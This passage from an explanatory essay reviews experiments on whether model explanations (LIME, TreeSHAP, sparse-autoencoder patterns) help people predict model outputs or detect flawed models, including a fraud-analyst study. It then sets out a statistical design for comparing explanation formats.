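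| Similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Words highlighted at random | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The last row gives a reason to be cautious about behavioural value. Random highlights contain no information about the review, yet they produced most of LIME's gain, so LIME's choice of words can explain only a small part of that gain.

Explanations helped much less in a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive. They added almost nothing to what people could already work out, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. The researchers could have predicted this from a pilot without explanations, before recruiting anyone for the full study.

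Guo and colleagues also ran a small audit in which an overseer had to say whether a model had learned from toxic comments. Showing the overseer more patterns from a sparse autoencoder helped slightly, and five patterns gave a gain of four points. Three patterns already contained nearly all the useful information, so the overseer failed to use much of it. However, the overseer was a language model, and it had only two models to tell apart.

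### Fraud analysts gained confidence and lost time

Few experiments have tested explanations on professionals doing their normal work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports one with three fraud analysts who review online purchases. A model scores each transaction's fraud risk, and the analysts mainly handle those in the uncertain middle range. They can approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

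The analysts judged 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. The main outcome was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a $300 loss, because of penalties and further fraud, and declining a legitimate $100 order counted as an $80 loss. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter are attribution methods for models built from decision trees, like the one used here.

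| Display | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds declined | Legitimate orders declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Data and model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 38.7% | 10.0% |
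| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62 | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The model's score made the analysts faster. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve their decisions, and two of the three methods slowed them down by about 15 seconds per transaction. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of was over ten percentage points higher than with the score alone.

If declining a fraudulent order counts as a hit, sensitivity (d') was about 1.16 with the score alone and between 0.93 and 1.12 with the three explanation methods. The criterion rose from 0.60 to between 0.71 and 0.85, so the analysts may have needed more evidence to decline an order when they saw explanations. These differences could be due to chance, since each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts also saw the methods one after another, so the order could have affected the results.

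An earlier experiment with the same analysts found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. In that study, half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one, and the researchers counted every error equally. Neither the fraud rate nor the equal weighting matched the analysts' real job. The later study shows why the weighting matters. The model's score raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but it mostly prevented errors that cost little, so it did not significantly reduce lost revenue.

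Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report a similar mismatch in a simplified version of matching research papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from common explanation methods found them helpful, but their decisions were statistically worse. A tool designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents but didn't explain the model, did improve decisions.

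No one in either experiment was asked to find a defect in the model. The fraud analysts were looking for bad transactions, so an explanation could have revealed a serious flaw in the model without affecting any of the measured outcomes.

### A study that measures both scores

To test whether prediction scores forecast how well people detect unwanted behaviour, a study needs to give the same people both tasks, using the same models and explanation formats. It also needs to include models without unwanted behaviour, to measure false alarms.

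The researchers could build the models in pairs, one with a defect and one without. The sound version of the bank's model would have the same income limits but approve every middle earner. For each pair, they should edit the suspect feature to confirm the defect, and publish the share of outputs that the edit changes. Testing defects that affect 5%, 20% and 50% of outputs would show whether the link between the scores weakens as the maximum possible gain in prediction accuracy falls. Some sound models should also use a feature that looks suspicious but is harmless, such as the applicant's university in a case where it isn't a proxy for anything.

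Each participant would see one format, so that nothing learned from one explanation carries over to another. Two further groups would see no explanation or an uninformative one. Everyone would judge eight models, four flawed and four sound, but never both twins from a pair. A session could run as follows:

1. For each model, the participant studies ten cases with the outputs and, if the group has them, explanations.
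2. The participant predicts the outputs for ten ordinary new cases.
3. The participant says whether the model breaks the stated policy, how likely that is, and which feature is responsible.
4. After judging all eight models, the participant predicts outputs for cases in which only the suspect feature changes.

Half the participants should do the third step before the second, because making predictions may lead people to examine explanations more closely. The edited cases come last because they would reveal the defects. The first policy question will still make people look for defects, so only their judgment of the first model can show what they notice unprompted, and only if they haven't been told what kind of defect to expect.

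Participants need to know what counts as a good answer. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers must at least tell them what the possible facts are, how common each one is, what actions they can take and how they will be scored. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that claimed to have found biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions. Only ten had given participants enough information to support the claim.

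This advice conflicts with testing whether people notice a defect unprompted, because a policy such as "the model must not use sex" reveals where to look. A compromise is to tell participants that half the models break at least one rule in a long policy, without saying which. The researchers could give a second group the specific rule and measure how much difference the hint makes.

### Six formats are too few

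For the detection score, the researchers can estimate sensitivity and criterion together in a single regression:

P(object) = Φ(d' × x − c)

Here x is ½ for a flawed model and −½ for a sound one, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The regression can also allow for differences between people and between models. Fifty participants per format would give each format 200 judgments of flawed models and 200 of sound ones. If people objected to 60% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones, d' would be 1.09, give or take about 0.26. The true uncertainty would be larger, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

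The harder problem is testing whether formats that score better on prediction also score better on detection. Each format supplies only one data point for this test, however many people use it. The table shows the approximate 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Number of formats | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

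With only six formats, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from moderately negative to almost perfect. Recruiting ten times as many people would make each format's scores more accurate, but it would not narrow this range, because there would still be only six formats. Noisy scores also pull the observed correlation towards zero. If noise accounts for 30% of the variance between formats on each test, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as about 0.42 on average.

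Researchers can get more data points by varying each format, as Nofshin and colleagues did with attributions. Five basic formats in four versions each, with different lengths or degrees of faithfulness, would give 20. Versions of the same format will produce similar results, though, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated formats would, and the analysis has to account for that.

Careful people probably do better on both tests whatever explanation they see, so a strong correlation between individual participants' scores wouldn't show that the best format for prediction is also the best for oversight. This is true even though having hundreds of participants allows a fairly precise estimate. With 300 people, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.40. The researchers should report the correlation between participants' scores within each format separately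 from the correlation across formats.

An organisation that has to choose a format may care less about the correlation than about the cost of relying on the wrong score:

Selection loss = highest d' of any format − d' of the format with the best prediction score

If rules gave the best predictions and had a d' of 0.9, while counterfactuals had the highest d' at 1.3, choosing the format by prediction would give a d' 0.4 lower than the best available. Chance affects which format scores highest, so the researchers should pick the top format on each score using half of the participants and calculate the loss from the other half. This measure can be used with six formats, but the result applies only to those six.

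Before collecting data, the researchers should register the main detection outcome, the exclusions, the regression and the loss they would consider too large. They should also choose the main prediction score in advance. If they could choose between ordinary and edited cases afterwards, they could probably find support for either conclusion, because the edited cases already come close to testing detection.
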